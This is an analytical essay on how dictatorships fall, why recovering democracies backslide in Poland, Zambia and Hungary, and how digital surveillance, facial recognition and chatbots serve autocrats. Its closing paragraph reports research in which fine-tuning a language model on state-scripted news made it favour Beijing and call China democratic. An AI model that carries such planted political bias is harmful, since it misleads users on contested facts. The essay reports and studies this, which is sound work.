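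Recoveries also come in waves. Djuve and colleagues find that breakdowns have followed cycles since 1789, and Brownlee finds that dictatorships became less durable after 1989. Of the sixteen countries with communist regimes in 1988, within a few years five had ceased to exist, one had descended into warlordism, five had become democracies, and only five still had their old rulers. A constant rate averages these few years with long periods in which little happened, so it is a poor guide to any particular decade.

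### Regimes born in revolution

Apart from a handful of Gulf monarchies, the most durable dictatorships of the past century began in violent social revolutions. Political scientists define these as revolutions in which a mass movement from outside the state overthrows the old regime by force and then tries to remake society. Lachapelle, Levitsky, Way and colleagues studied all authoritarian regimes from 1900 to 2015 in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (2020) and found that revolutionary ones lasted unusually long, despite wars, economic disasters and failed policies. They averaged nearly 40 years in power, compared with 15 for the others, according to The World's *Revolutions and lasting change* (2020).

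Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, count only twenty revolutionary regimes among 355 dictatorships. Mexico's lasted from 1915 to 2000 and the Soviet Union's from 1917 to 1991. China's dates from 1949, Vietnam's from 1954 and Cuba's from 1959, and all three were still in power when the book came out. By contrast, Finland's revolutionary government of 1918 lasted eleven weeks, and the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979.

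According to Levitsky and Way, 71 percent of revolutionary regimes survived for at least thirty years, compared with 19 percent of other dictatorships. Under the survival formula, those shares imply annual failure rates of about 1.1 and 5.5 percent, or half-lives of roughly 60 and 12 years. This agrees with their estimate that revolutionary regimes broke down at barely a fifth of the usual rate. The gap remains when they control for income, growth, oil and type of regime. Revolutionary regimes also fail less than half as often as other party-based dictatorships.

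They argue that revolutionaries provoke enemies by seizing property or exporting the revolution, which usually leads to civil war or invasion. These wars destroy some new regimes, as happened in Hungary in 1919. In the regimes that win, the war has bound the leaders together, given them a new army staffed with their own comrades, and destroyed churches, landowners or parties that might have organized against them. Leaders with that history rarely defect. Vietnam's Communist leadership had no defections during the war with the United States, and Cuba's had none during the economic collapse after Soviet aid ended.

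A third factor could have caused both the revolutions and the durability of the regimes that followed. Levitsky and Way reply that revolutions happen where states are weak or collapsing, which should make the next regime fragile. Their answer is reasonable, but with twenty cases nobody can rule out other explanations.

These advantages fade over time. The leaders' unity goes first, as the founding generation dies and ambition and patronage replace the shared threat that held them together. The ability to carry out massacres also weakens, because later officers are ordinary professionals who may be unwilling to fire on crowds. Surveillance and the habit of military obedience last much longer.

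Long survival does not show that a regime is permanent. China's regime had lasted 77 years by 2026. About two in five regimes would last that long at an annual failure rate of 1.1 percent, and 93 percent would at 0.1 percent, so one regime's survival is unsurprising at either rate. Over a thousand years, however, 37 percent of regimes would survive at the lower rate and fewer than one in 50,000 at the higher. Eleven of the twenty revolutionary regimes have already ended, so the group as a whole was not permanent.

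### Why rates appear to fall with age

Because easier cases recover first, a pattern like V-Dem's ten-year limit could arise even if no regime ever became harder to remove. Suppose 100 democracies break down. Fifty have a recovery rate of 15 percent a year, perhaps because their courts and parties are still strong, and the other fifty have a rate of 1 percent. These rates never change.

| Years since breakdown | Fast group still dictatorships | Slow group still dictatorships | Recovery rate for all that remain |
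|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 8.0% |
| 10 | 11 | 45 | 3.8% |
| 20 | 2 | 41 | 1.8% |
| 40 | 0 | 34 | 1.1% |

The overall rate starts at 8 percent, the average of 15 and 1. After ten years, exp(−0.15 × 10) = 22 percent of the fast group and exp(−0.01 × 10) = 90 percent of the slow group remain. Four out of five survivors are now in the slow group, so the overall rate has dropped to 3.8 percent. After twenty years it is 1.8 percent. The rate falls only because dictatorships in the fast group end sooner, but an observer who saw only the last column would conclude that dictatorships become entrenched as they get older.

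The invented numbers are plausible. Actual military regimes fall at a rate of about 13 percent a year and revolutionary regimes at about 1.1 percent, though these rates measure regime failure, not democratic recovery.

Events that change a regime's prospects can help distinguish this sorting from real entrenchment. Bernhard and colleagues found that a dictatorship which allows competitive elections is in most danger during the first few, and becomes safer if it keeps winning. Some of that may still be sorting, since the weakest rulers lose early. Levitsky and Way describe the opposite pattern, in which individual revolutionary regimes grow more fragile over the decades. So an old dictatorship might be stronger or weaker than it was when young, and we can't tell which from the falling rate alone.

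When a country's democracy has just failed, no one yet knows which group the country belongs to, so its estimated chance of recovery is an average across both groups. Each year without recovery is evidence that it belongs to the slow group, which lowers the estimate even if nothing inside the country has changed.

### The ways out

Geddes and colleagues divide the endings of dictatorships into forced ones (coups, uprisings, insurgencies and invasions) and unforced ones (elections and rule changes by insiders). Fewer than one in five forced endings led to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of unforced ones. Since a little under half of all endings led to democracy, these figures imply that roughly three-quarters of transitions to democracy happened without force. The comparison does not prove that avoiding force helps, because force ended more than 80 percent of personalist regimes,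 and those countries may have had poor prospects for democracy however their regimes ended.

**Lost elections.** In 2000, an opposition party defeated Mexico's ruling party and ended the longest-lived revolutionary regime. Elections threaten rulers most when they are competitive, which Bernhard and colleagues define as having real opposition parties and no clear evidence that irregularities settled the result. Their estimates imply that the odds of a move to democracy are about 3.5 times those of a closed dictatorship after one competitive election and nearly six times after two, but only about twice after four, though few dictatorships stayed competitive that long. Vladimir Putin's Russia instead held regular elections that he or his stand-in was sure to win, which was safer for him.

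Brownlee, who studied 158 regimes between 1975 and 2004, disagrees in part. He found that dictatorships with competitive elections were no more likely than others to lose power, but that democracy was more likely to follow if they did. The two results may be compatible, because Brownlee treats competitive regimes as one group, while Bernhard and colleagues track the number of elections. If the risk of losing power is concentrated in the first three elections, averaging over all years would dilute it.

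An election can remove a ruler only if candidates dare to run, citizens vote against the government, officials report the count and the security forces let the winner take office. Geddes and colleagues do not count a dictatorship as over until the winner has taken office.

**Splits in the elite.** In Zambia in 1991, economic crisis and protest led members of the ruling party to abandon it in large numbers, and its one-party regime collapsed. One of those who left explained that "only a stupid fly" follows a dead body to the grave. Officials have to believe that the ruler is vulnerable and that others will defect with them. Djuve and colleagues find that regimes since 1789 have most often ended through coups or changes that the rulers guided, both of which begin with people close to power. Insiders have troops, money and media access that ordinary citizens lack, so a few of them can be enough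 to bring down a regime. But insiders who carry out a coup often want to rule, and the usual result is another dictatorship.

**Soldiers who refuse to fire.** In August 1991, hardliners trying to reverse Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms sent tanks into Moscow. The troops did not storm the parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup attempt collapsed within three days. Levitsky and Way connect the Soviet leaders' difficulty in using force to the passing of the revolutionary generation. In Beijing two years earlier, veterans of the Chinese revolution were still able to unite the party behind a crackdown, and the army cleared Tiananmen Square. Geddes and colleagues do not count refusals separately, because they happen during uprisings or coups, so the data don't show how often they occur. For a refusal to work, enough commanders or ordinary soldiers have to disobey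 at once, at great personal risk.

**Mass protest.** Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali fled Tunisia in January 2011 after weeks of demonstrations. Soldiers and civilians who had supported him then worked together to move the country to democracy, which lasted about a decade. Similar protests toppled the Shah of Iran in 1979, and a theocracy replaced him. Iran's outcome is more typical. Popular uprisings lead to democracy less often than opposition election victories do. By 2014, protests and rebellions in the Arab world had ended four dictatorships, and only Tunisia's had been replaced by a democracy. Protests that topple a dictator require many ordinary people to risk beatings, prison or death, and some of the regime's own servants to give way.

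**Death and failed succession.** Dictatorships outlast their dictators about half the time, so a ruler's death often changes little. When President René Barrientos of Bolivia died in 1969, the head of the army pushed aside his constitutional successor and set up a junta. After Francisco Franco died in 1975, King Juan Carlos and Adolfo Suárez dismantled the Spanish dictatorship that the old guard had trusted them to preserve. A ruler's death opens the way to democracy only if a successor wants change or the ruler's inner circle cannot agree on who should come next.

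**Economic crisis.** President Suharto had ruled Indonesia for three decades when the Asian financial crisis wrecked its economy, and he resigned in May 1998 amid riots. Djuve and colleagues find that low incomes and slow or negative growth both make breakdown more likely, and that poverty is linked especially to uprisings. Geddes and colleagues argue that earlier researchers wrongly concluded that crises do not destabilize dictatorships because they counted only the collapses that led to democracy. A crisis makes it harder for a ruler to reward supporters, but it brings down a regime only if unpaid officials or angry citizens act on it, and Cuba's rulers survived one of the worst crises.

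**Foreign defeat or pressure.** Foreign armies can remove regimes that no domestic opponent could. Vietnam's invasion ended the Khmer Rouge's rule in 1979, and Geddes and colleagues list three dictatorships that fell directly to foreign occupation: the Dominican Republic's in 1965, Afghanistan's in 2001 and Iraq's in 2003. Such removals are rare. Defeat abroad without occupation can also discredit rulers, as it did in Argentina after the Falklands War. The loss of a foreign patron has probably mattered more often, since many dictatorships fell when the Cold War ended and superpower aid stopped. These routes all require either another state that is able and willing to act or a patron that can withdraw its support. An invader can bring down a regime without any help from the country's citizens, which may be one reason democracy so seldom follows.

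### Rulers' mistakes

These routes overlap. Slobodan Milošević lost power in Serbia in 2000 because he ran in an election against a united opposition, his officials inflated the vote, and strikes and protests then forced him to resign. If he had cancelled the election or counted the votes honestly, events would have gone differently. In *Democracy by mistake* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Treisman examined every democratization since 1800 and concluded that rulers deliberately chose to share or give up power in at most about a third of cases. In more than two-thirds, they were trying to prevent democracy and made mistakes that led to it.

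In a 2017 version of *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman lists rulers' most common blunders. They call elections or start wars and then lose them, ignore unrest until it overwhelms them, or begin limited reforms that get out of hand. Sometimes a ruling group chooses a leader who secretly favors democracy. He attributes these mistakes to biases such as overconfidence and the illusion of control. Violence can also backfire. BloombergQuint's *History is filled with self destructing dictators* describes his example of Hussain Muhammad Ershad in Bangladesh, who had to resign after the police shooting of an opposition activist at a rally set off an uprising.

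The rival view is that rulers democratize deliberately. Treisman sets out its main variants in *Democracy by mistake*, a magazine version of his argument in Asterisk. A ruler might give people the vote to prevent a revolution or to persuade men to fight for the country. One faction might extend the vote to its own likely supporters to beat another. Game theorists have worked out these accounts in detail, but Treisman thinks the historical record supports them in only a minority of cases.

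Treisman's count relies on judgments about what rulers intended, which hindsight makes difficult. A dictator who loses an election he had an 80 percent chance of winning may have made a sensible bet in calling it. If cancelling would have brought riots, holding the election may even have been his best option. Some of the mistakes Treisman counts could therefore be reasonable gambles that failed, so his figure of two-thirds is probably best read as an upper limit on real errors. It is still strong evidence against the idea that rulers usually leave when it suits them.

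For a mistake to bring down a ruler, someone also has to take advantage of it. An overconfident ruler who calls an election will stay in office if no one runs against him, and a botched massacre brings down a government only if people protest in the streets afterwards. Even if the ruler falls, whether democracy follows depends on who is ready to take over.

Because rulers make mistakes, a regime's strength is a less reliable guide to its future. In 1985 the Soviet Communist Party had been in power for 68 years and had a vast security service, a loyal army and almost no organized opposition. That year its Politburo chose Gorbachev as leader, expecting him to preserve the system. He made concessions that he thought would strengthen it, but the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

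## Why restored democracies often slip back

Most democracies restored since 1994 have declined again within five years. One reason is that a ruler can lose office in a day, as Milošević did, but the judges he appointed and the laws he passed remain, and the next government has to work with them. Bianchi and colleagues, who reviewed 30 cases between 1990 and 2022, give two other reasons. New leaders often keep the powers they inherit, and the rest of the world has become less helpful to countries trying to rebuild.

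### What the old government leaves behind

Autocratizing leaders appoint loyalists to courts, ministries and public broadcasters, often for terms that run well past the next election. Under Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's president from 2019 through 2022, the number of military personnel in senior posts rose by 438. Such leaders also change laws. In January 2016 Poland's Law and Justice party, which had just won power, let the treasury minister hire and fire the heads of public radio and television. Dozens of journalists and managers soon lost their jobs or resigned under pressure. Between 1990 and 2024, 130 countries adopted laws or policies that restrict non-governmental organizations, and these stay in force until someone repeals them.

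Maithripala Sirisena became president of Sri Lanka in 2015 after promising to limit the powers of the presidency and free the courts from political control. Loyalists of his predecessor, Mahinda Rajapaksa, still staffed many of the institutions Sirisena meant to reform and could obstruct him. Sirisena himself also did damage in 2018, when he tried to make Rajapaksa prime minister.

Coalitions that defeat autocrats usually combine committed democrats with politicians who mainly want office. Once they govern, they can use the powers the old ruler collected against their own critics, and the only people who can give up those powers now benefit from them. In Peru, Congress stopped President Pedro Castillo from dissolving it and ruling by decree in 2022. Its members then brought the Constitutional Court and the ombudsman's office under their influence and shielded themselves from corruption investigations.

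Western governments and international bodies were spending more than $10 billion a year on democracy assistance by 2015. Many have since cut their funding, and they complain less about rigged elections because they fear pushing countries towards China or Russia, which offer aid without democratic conditions. Voters' support for democracy has also fallen by 15 percent in Latin America over thirteen years. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele has imprisoned about 2 percent of the population, many without due process, and his approval rating is above 80 percent.

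These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them comes mostly from cases that went wrong. Bianchi and colleagues say the same problems held back Mali and Malawi, the only two recoveries since 1994 that passed the researchers' five-year test. So the three causes don't clearly separate lasting recoveries from failed ones, although both of these recoveries did fail a year later. The causes also do little to explain why recoveries before 1994 lasted longer. Loyalists and ambitious successors are not new, and a fall in aid after 2015 cannot have caused earlier relapses.

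### Poland: slow repair and fast repair

A government that wants to undo its predecessor's work can follow the rules or break them, and Poland's has done some of each. Following the rules lets the predecessor's loyalists delay or veto reform until the next election. Breaking them is faster, but it weakens the respect for law that the government set out to restore and gives the next autocrat a precedent.

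The Law and Justice party governed Poland from 2015 to 2023. It refused to recognize judges the previous parliament had chosen for the Constitutional Tribunal, which rules on whether laws are constitutional, and installed its own judges instead. It also took control of the council that selects ordinary judges.

Donald Tusk's coalition took office in Poland in December 2023 and broke with normal procedure to reform the public media. It dismissed the managers, and when the Constitutional Tribunal objected, it put the companies into liquidation under commercial law and rebuilt them under new managers. *Democratic Recovery After Significant Backsliding* (Carothers and Carrier, 2025) reports that critics of these steps included the Stefan Batory Foundation, a pro-democracy group that has helped draft the government's judicial reforms. Public media no longer broadcast propaganda for Law and Justice,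 but observers think they now lean towards Tusk.

The government mostly followed the rules in trying to reform the courts and got almost nowhere. President Andrzej Duda, a Law and Justice ally, blocked its bills to reform the Tribunal, with the Tribunal's help. The coalition lacks the three-fifths majority in the lower house needed to override a presidential veto. In February 2025, the Tribunal's president accused the coalition of a "systemic coup d'état" and announced a criminal inquiry. Reformers hoped that the presidential election that June would end the deadlock, but Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice supported, narrowly won. His five-year term will outlast the current parliament's, which ends in 2027.

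Some of the damage would be hard to repair even without a veto. Since 2018, thousands of judges, whom Poles call "neo-judges", have taken office through the politicized council. If their appointments are invalid, all the sentences, divorces and contract rulings they have signed may be invalid too. If the appointments stand, Law and Justice keeps much of its influence over the courts. Reformers disagree about whether to remove these judges, review them one by one, make them compete for their posts again or leave them alone.

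Poland's score on the Liberal Democracy Index has still risen by 0.228 since 2022, the second-largest gain among the ten countries with current U-turns in Nord and colleagues' data. Since the main judicial reforms failed, most of that gain presumably came from changes that needed no new law, such as an end to government pressure on judges and journalists. Carothers and Carrier make a similar point about Brazil. Bolsonaro attacked the courts and the press constantly but changed few institutions, so his successor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, could restore a good deal by stopping the attacks.

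### Zambia: a reformer who kept the powers

In Zambia the main problem was the conduct of the new Patriotic Front government. Autocratization began under it in 2011, and by 2013 the country was an electoral autocracy on V-Dem's scale. The government closed newspapers and television stations, and in 2017 it jailed the opposition leader, Hakainde Hichilema, on a treason charge. Hichilema won the presidency in August 2021, in an election that churches and other civic groups had organized to monitor. By 2022 Zambia was an electoral democracy again.

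Hichilema's government in Zambia started well. It repealed the law against defaming the president, let banned radio and television stations return to the air and approved a law on access to official information. But it kept the Public Order Act of 1955 and used it to control opposition meetings, as the previous government had. It also kept a cybercrime law that the Patriotic Front had passed in its last year in power, and in 2023 police arrested several opposition leaders for online posts. In late 2024 Hichilema dismissed three Constitutional Court judges. In 2025 Nord and colleagues again classified Zambia as an electoral autocracy, though close to the line between autocracy and democracy.

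This may be partly because voters gave Hichilema little reason to continue. Zambia was deep in debt when he took over, and Carothers and Carrier observe that leaders often expect more credit for economic improvement than for independent courts. When living standards stayed low, criticism grew, and the government could use the old laws to suppress it.

Zambia's President Hichilema won a second term on 13 August 2026 with about 61 percent of the vote, against 38 percent for Brian Mundubile. The authorities raided leading opposition figures on election night, according to allAfrica's *Zambia's Hichilema Wins Second Presidential Term* (2026). Observers raised concerns about attacks on opposition rallies and bias in the state media, according to The New York Times's *Zambia’s President Wins Re-election* (2026). Mundubile rejected the result but gave no evidence of manipulation. The government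 changed the electoral law at the last minute, according to the Institute for Security Studies's *Zambia* (2026). The number of directly elected seats in parliament rose from 156 to 226, and Hichilema's party had won 138 of them by late August.

Zambia is not necessarily stuck. Reuters' *Zambia's Hichilema re-elected though cost-of-living pressures dent his support* (2026) reports that Mundubile did better than expected, mainly because of the cost of living. Hichilema won in 2021 against a government that controlled the state media and restricted his meetings, so an opponent might unseat him in the same way.

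### Hungary: sixteen years undone in one election

In 2010, after the global financial crisis had hit Hungary hard, voters gave Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution. The historian Ferenc Laczó, in Review of Democracy's *From Worst Offender to New Source of Hope* (2026), calls this two-thirds rule the weak point of Hungary's post-communist system. The country had a powerful constitutional court and strong checks on government, but a single party with two-thirds of the seats could remove them all. Orbán used his supermajority to reshape the courts and the media and to build a large patronage system.

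Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider whom few Hungarians had heard of three years earlier. Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, names corruption as a primary reason why Fidesz lost so much support. Magyar's party, Tisza, took 71 percent of the seats. Orbán's election rules favour the largest party, so they enlarged Tisza's majority. In 2014 the same rules had given Fidesz two-thirds of the seats for less than half of the vote.

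Magyar became prime minister on 9 May and moved quickly. His government closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Fidesz had created to intimidate non-governmental organizations. It set up an agency to recover stolen public assets and arranged to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the European Union. After parliament passed a new media law, public television suspended its news and showed a written apology for years of lying, as Szijarto (2026) describes in *Will Hungary’s Liberation From Orbán Lead to Lasting Democratization?*

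On 13 July Hungary's parliament amended the constitution to remove President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz lawmakers had elected, according to ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). He signed the amendment five days later and stepped down. He said he had no choice because he respected the letter of the law, according to The Irish Times' *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026). Magyar removed a hostile president within ten weeks without breaking any rule on changing the constitution, while Tusk has had to govern alongside two.

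Much of the old system remains in Hungary. In *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, Princeton sociologist Scheppele (2026) points to officials who can still block reform, a weakened civil service and an empty treasury. Scheppele considers the damage deeper than in Poland, Brazil or the United States, partly because it built up over four terms, long enough for many people to have known nothing else. Recovering money lost to corruption will also be slow because, as Carothers notes, Fidesz had made much of that corruption legal.

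The supermajority gives Magyar a way around Poland's dilemma, since he can act both quickly and lawfully, but hardly anyone can stop him if he goes too far. Removing Sulyok by constitutional change is uncomfortably close to what Orbán's majority did to András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court. It used its new constitution to end his term more than three years early, after he had criticized its judicial reforms. The cases differ because Baka was defending the independence of the courts, while Sulyok was a possible obstacle to restoring it. Still, a future government could use the same argument against a president it disliked, just by calling him a loyalist of the previous government.

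Carothers is fairly confident about the new government's democratic intentions, and Szijarto, writing in late October, wants it to use its power more cautiously. Magyar's promised reform of the electoral system is a good test. If Tisza passes rules that would give it fewer seats for the same share of the vote, it will have given up the kind of power that Hichilema kept.

V-Dem considers recovery "close to impossible" once a decline has lasted more than ten years. Hungarian voters removed their government in an ordinary election after more than fifteen years of decline, so a long decline does not by itself make rulers impossible to remove. But V-Dem's claim is about returning to the previous level of democracy, which Hungary hasn't done yet. The first V-Dem scores to cover the new government should appear in 2027, and the recovery can't be called durable before 2031. Even a full recovery would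 be only one case against V-Dem's claim.

Hungary also had advantages that most countries under entrenched rulers lack. It belongs to the European Union, which had withheld money from Orbán's government, and the opposition could still win its elections, even though they were unfair. The result is much weaker evidence about a country like China, where no one can vote the government out.

### Which resistance works, and when

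In *Unity makes strength*, Panzano and Tomini (2026) compared 69 declines that began in democracies between 2000 and 2023, 43 of which had not led to breakdown. They used a database of news reports to count acts of resistance by courts and civil servants, opposition parties, peaceful and violent protesters, and foreign governments or organizations, and looked for combinations that consistently accompanied survival. No single kind of resistance was present in every surviving democracy, but four combinations covered 42 of the 43.

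| Pattern | Who resisted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broad alliance | Courts or officials together with peaceful protesters, plus either opposition parties or foreign pressure | Poland, 2015–23 |
| Institutions alone | Judges or officials, with little help from anyone else | Peru, 2016–23 |
| Party politics | Opposition parties, or rebels inside the ruling party, without violent protest | South Korea, 2013–17 |
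| Weak incumbent | Hardly anyone, but the government lacked the will or the means to finish the job | Moldova |

The broad alliance accounts for 20 cases, party politics for 15 and institutions alone for two. The alliance pattern also held up best when Panzano and Tomini changed which cases they included. Violent protest did not help, and two of the patterns include its absence, perhaps because violence gives governments an excuse for repression.

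The main weakness is that a democracy counts as a survivor if it had not broken down by 2023, even if it was still declining. Under V-Dem's usual threshold for autocratization, 25 declines had not led to breakdown, but only seven of those had ended. Indonesia is one of the survivors, yet Nord and colleagues classify it as an electoral autocracy from 2024. The categories are also rough. South Korea counts as a case without resistance from institutions, although the Constitutional Court had to approve President Park Geun-hye's removal. And when courts still rule against a government, this may be partly a sign that the government hasn't captured them, rather than the reason it fails. The patterns fit less well in very poor countries and in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia, where many recent recoveries took place.

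Carothers and Carrier put less weight on institutions. They found that in Brazil, Poland, Senegal and Zambia, citizens' groups and clever opposition tactics, above all broad coalitions, did most to defeat the leader at the polls. Courts helped in Brazil and Senegal but not in Poland or Zambia, where the ruling party had influence over them. The other study is about avoiding breakdown and theirs is about removing the leader, so both could be right. But the opposition won in all four countries they studied, so their findings don't show how often the same tactics fail. Hungary's opposition parties united for the 2022 election and lost badly, and in 2026 a single new party won.

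There is less direct evidence for early action than its popularity suggests. Panzano and Tomini did not test the timing of resistance, and the patterns they found fit short and long declines about equally well. V-Dem's four-year average for successful oppositions doesn't settle the question either, because weak autocrats may be easier to stop.

The better argument for early action is that every year in office gives a ruler more posts to fill. Poland had thousands of neo-judges after eight years of Law and Justice. In Senegal, President Macky Sall announced in February 2024 that he would postpone the election due that month. Large protests broke out, the Constitutional Council rejected the delay, and Bassirou Diomaye Faye won the vote on 24 March. The council had often sided with Sall before, so he might have succeeded with a few more years to choose its members.

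The earliest step is to protect institutions before anyone attacks them. In 2024 Germany wrote the structure of its Federal Constitutional Court into its constitution, including the number of judges and their twelve-year terms, so changing them now takes a two-thirds majority. Bianchi and colleagues recommend measures like this. A similar rule would not have stopped Orbán, who had two-thirds of the seats from the start. It should work better in Germany, where seats are roughly proportional to votes, so a single party is unlikely to win two-thirds of them.

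## What digital surveillance and censorship have done for autocrats so far

In Poland, Zambia and Hungary, opposition parties could still organize, campaign and win an election. Digital surveillance and censorship can block recovery earlier by helping rulers find potential organizers and suppress their writing. If these tools already work well, the annual recovery rate should have fallen, but nobody has measured that directly. Researchers have instead studied protest and regime collapse, which is only a partial substitute because another dictatorship often follows a collapse.

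### Are dictatorships lasting longer?

By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had almost 100,000 employees and at least 500,000 informants in a country of about 16 million. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright give these figures in CNAS's *The Digital Dictators* (2020) to show how many people surveillance used to require. They argue that rulers can now watch people with far fewer staff, and that dictatorships have become more durable. According to Democracy Digest, they found that the typical dictatorship lasted around ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 years since.

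That comparison probably overstates the change. About 3.8 percent of dictatorships collapsed each year from 2001 to 2017, compared with 4.9 percent in the postwar data that Bernhard and colleagues used. At constant rates, those figures imply average lifespans of 26 and 20 years, an increase far smaller than a doubling. Some of that increase may also reflect which regimes survived, since many fragile ones fell at the end of the Cold War, before most governments had digital tools.

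The same three researchers tested the claim more carefully in a working paper, *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020). The paper combined V-Dem experts' ratings of six practices, such as monitoring social media and shutting down the internet, into one index, then compared each dictatorship's score with what happened to the regime the following year.

In an average year, a dictatorship had a 58 percent chance of facing at least one protest. A one-unit rise in its index score, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered that chance by four to six percentage points. This estimate compares each regime with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries cannot explain the drop.

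The evidence that digital repression helps regimes survive is weaker. Regimes that scored one unit higher on digital repression than others were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year, which is about a third of the usual 3.7 percent risk. This effect was no longer statistically significant under two other standard methods. When a regime increased its own digital repression, the estimated effect on its risk of collapse was close to zero.

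We would expect this pattern if strong regimes both last longer and repress more online, without the repression helping them last. It doesn't prove that the tools are useless, because the data contain only 41 collapses, too few to detect a moderate effect within individual regimes.

Digital repression also went together with more torture and political killing. Frantz and colleagues think this is because surveillance helps the police identify whom to go after. In Egypt, the government put spyware on dissidents' phones and used what it learned to arrest at least 33 opposition figures. The political scientist Anita Gohdes found that the Syrian government targeted its violence at the opposition where it could monitor the internet and was more indiscriminate elsewhere. *How Authoritarianism Transforms* summarizes work by Xu Xu, who found that digital surveillance makes repression more targeted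 and reduces what a dictator has to spend on buying support.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI itself suppresses dissent comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which matched 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with local governments' purchases of facial-recognition systems. One police contract, in Heilongjiang province, called for a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

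Unrest leads police to buy AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of AI there rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A city with more AI could therefore have more protests even if the AI was preventing some of them, so comparing places that bought a lot of AI with places that bought little would give the wrong answer about AI's effect on protest.

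The economists got around this by using the weather. Some combinations of rain, thunder, visibility and other conditions make unrest more likely on days when people elsewhere in China are already protesting. The police do not control the weather, so the economists could test whether the same conditions produced less unrest in places that already had more police AI. They found that one standard deviation more police AI cut the weather's effect on unrest by a quarter, and by about half when the police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, also made no difference, which makes it less likely that the result only reflects better-run or richer local governments.

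The estimate of a quarter is imprecise because its standard error is about half its size, so the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a half. Only one in four of the recorded episodes was a protest, and the others were public demands and threats. All of them come from news reports, which the Chinese state can influence, though Beraja and colleagues found similar results for all three kinds of event. They also say they do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

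Two other findings may matter more in the long run. Police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. Firms that won their first security contract after unrest produced about 49 percent more software two years later and became three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression helped fund better products, some of which other governments then bought.

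### Who buys surveillance technology

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) tracked 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, ahead of the United States with 215. Mature democracies bought more per country, but autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China, especially in years of unrest. Their purchases of other advanced technology did not rise in those years. The imports coincided with a wider weakening of democratic institutions, although the trade data cannot show that the imports caused it.

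Selection bias can distort estimates of the technology's effect in either direction. Rich, well-organized regimes can afford more of it and would often have survived without it, which makes it look more effective than it is. Regimes that fear losing power also buy more, which makes it look less effective than it is.

Even in one country, it is hard to separate the effects of digital repression from those of physical force. After a fraudulent election in Cambodia in 2013, large protests broke out. The government temporarily blocked Facebook, set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet and gave itself more power over telecommunications firms. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. Frantz and colleagues present this as a success for digital repression, but the government had also used brute force against the protesters, and we can't tell from one country's history which mattered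 more.

In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) suspect that AI helps aspiring autocrats more than established ones. China spent decades building networks of neighbourhood committees and local police before it added AI. A government without those networks can now buy parts of the system ready-made. The researchers' claim still rests mostly on argument rather than measurement, but if it is right, existing AI may do more to cause democratic breakdowns than to prevent recoveries.

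### Censorship and propaganda in the age of chatbots

Chinese censorship now reaches private messages, according to *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026). In September 2025 a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. A user of WeChat, China's main messaging app, sent a colleague a joke about immortality that never arrived. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, explains that software scans posts first and people decide the doubtful cases. It isn't clear whether AI has made the whole system cheaper. A Taiwanese defence institute estimated that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on internal security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion.

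Other governments use similar tools. Russia's Oculus project automatically detects banned material and monitors the people who share it, according to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026). OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. The users had drafted promotional material that described sending the tool's results to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests abroad. These cases show that states and people close to them want to use language models for repression, but not how many dissidents the tools helped to catch.

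Early research on AI propaganda found modest effects. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the experiments. Messages written by GPT-3 raised Americans' support for policies such as a smoking ban by 2 to 4 percent. Three studies found no significant extra benefit from tailoring messages to the individual. Conversation seemed more persuasive, since three rounds with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by up to 20 percent, and the effect could last for two months. The models in those experiments are now several generations old. The participants were also mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, where they could easily find opposing views. An autocrat can delete those views, so the results are weak evidence of how well AI propaganda works in a dictatorship.

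State propaganda also reaches people through foreign chatbots. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*, researchers writing in Nature found more than three million Chinese documents containing state-influenced text in a public dataset that developers use to train language models. When they further trained Meta's Llama 2 on 6,400 news examples that followed a state script, its answers were friendlier to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. After 64,000 examples, the model described China as democratic. Commercial American models also gave friendlier answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, 84 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus.

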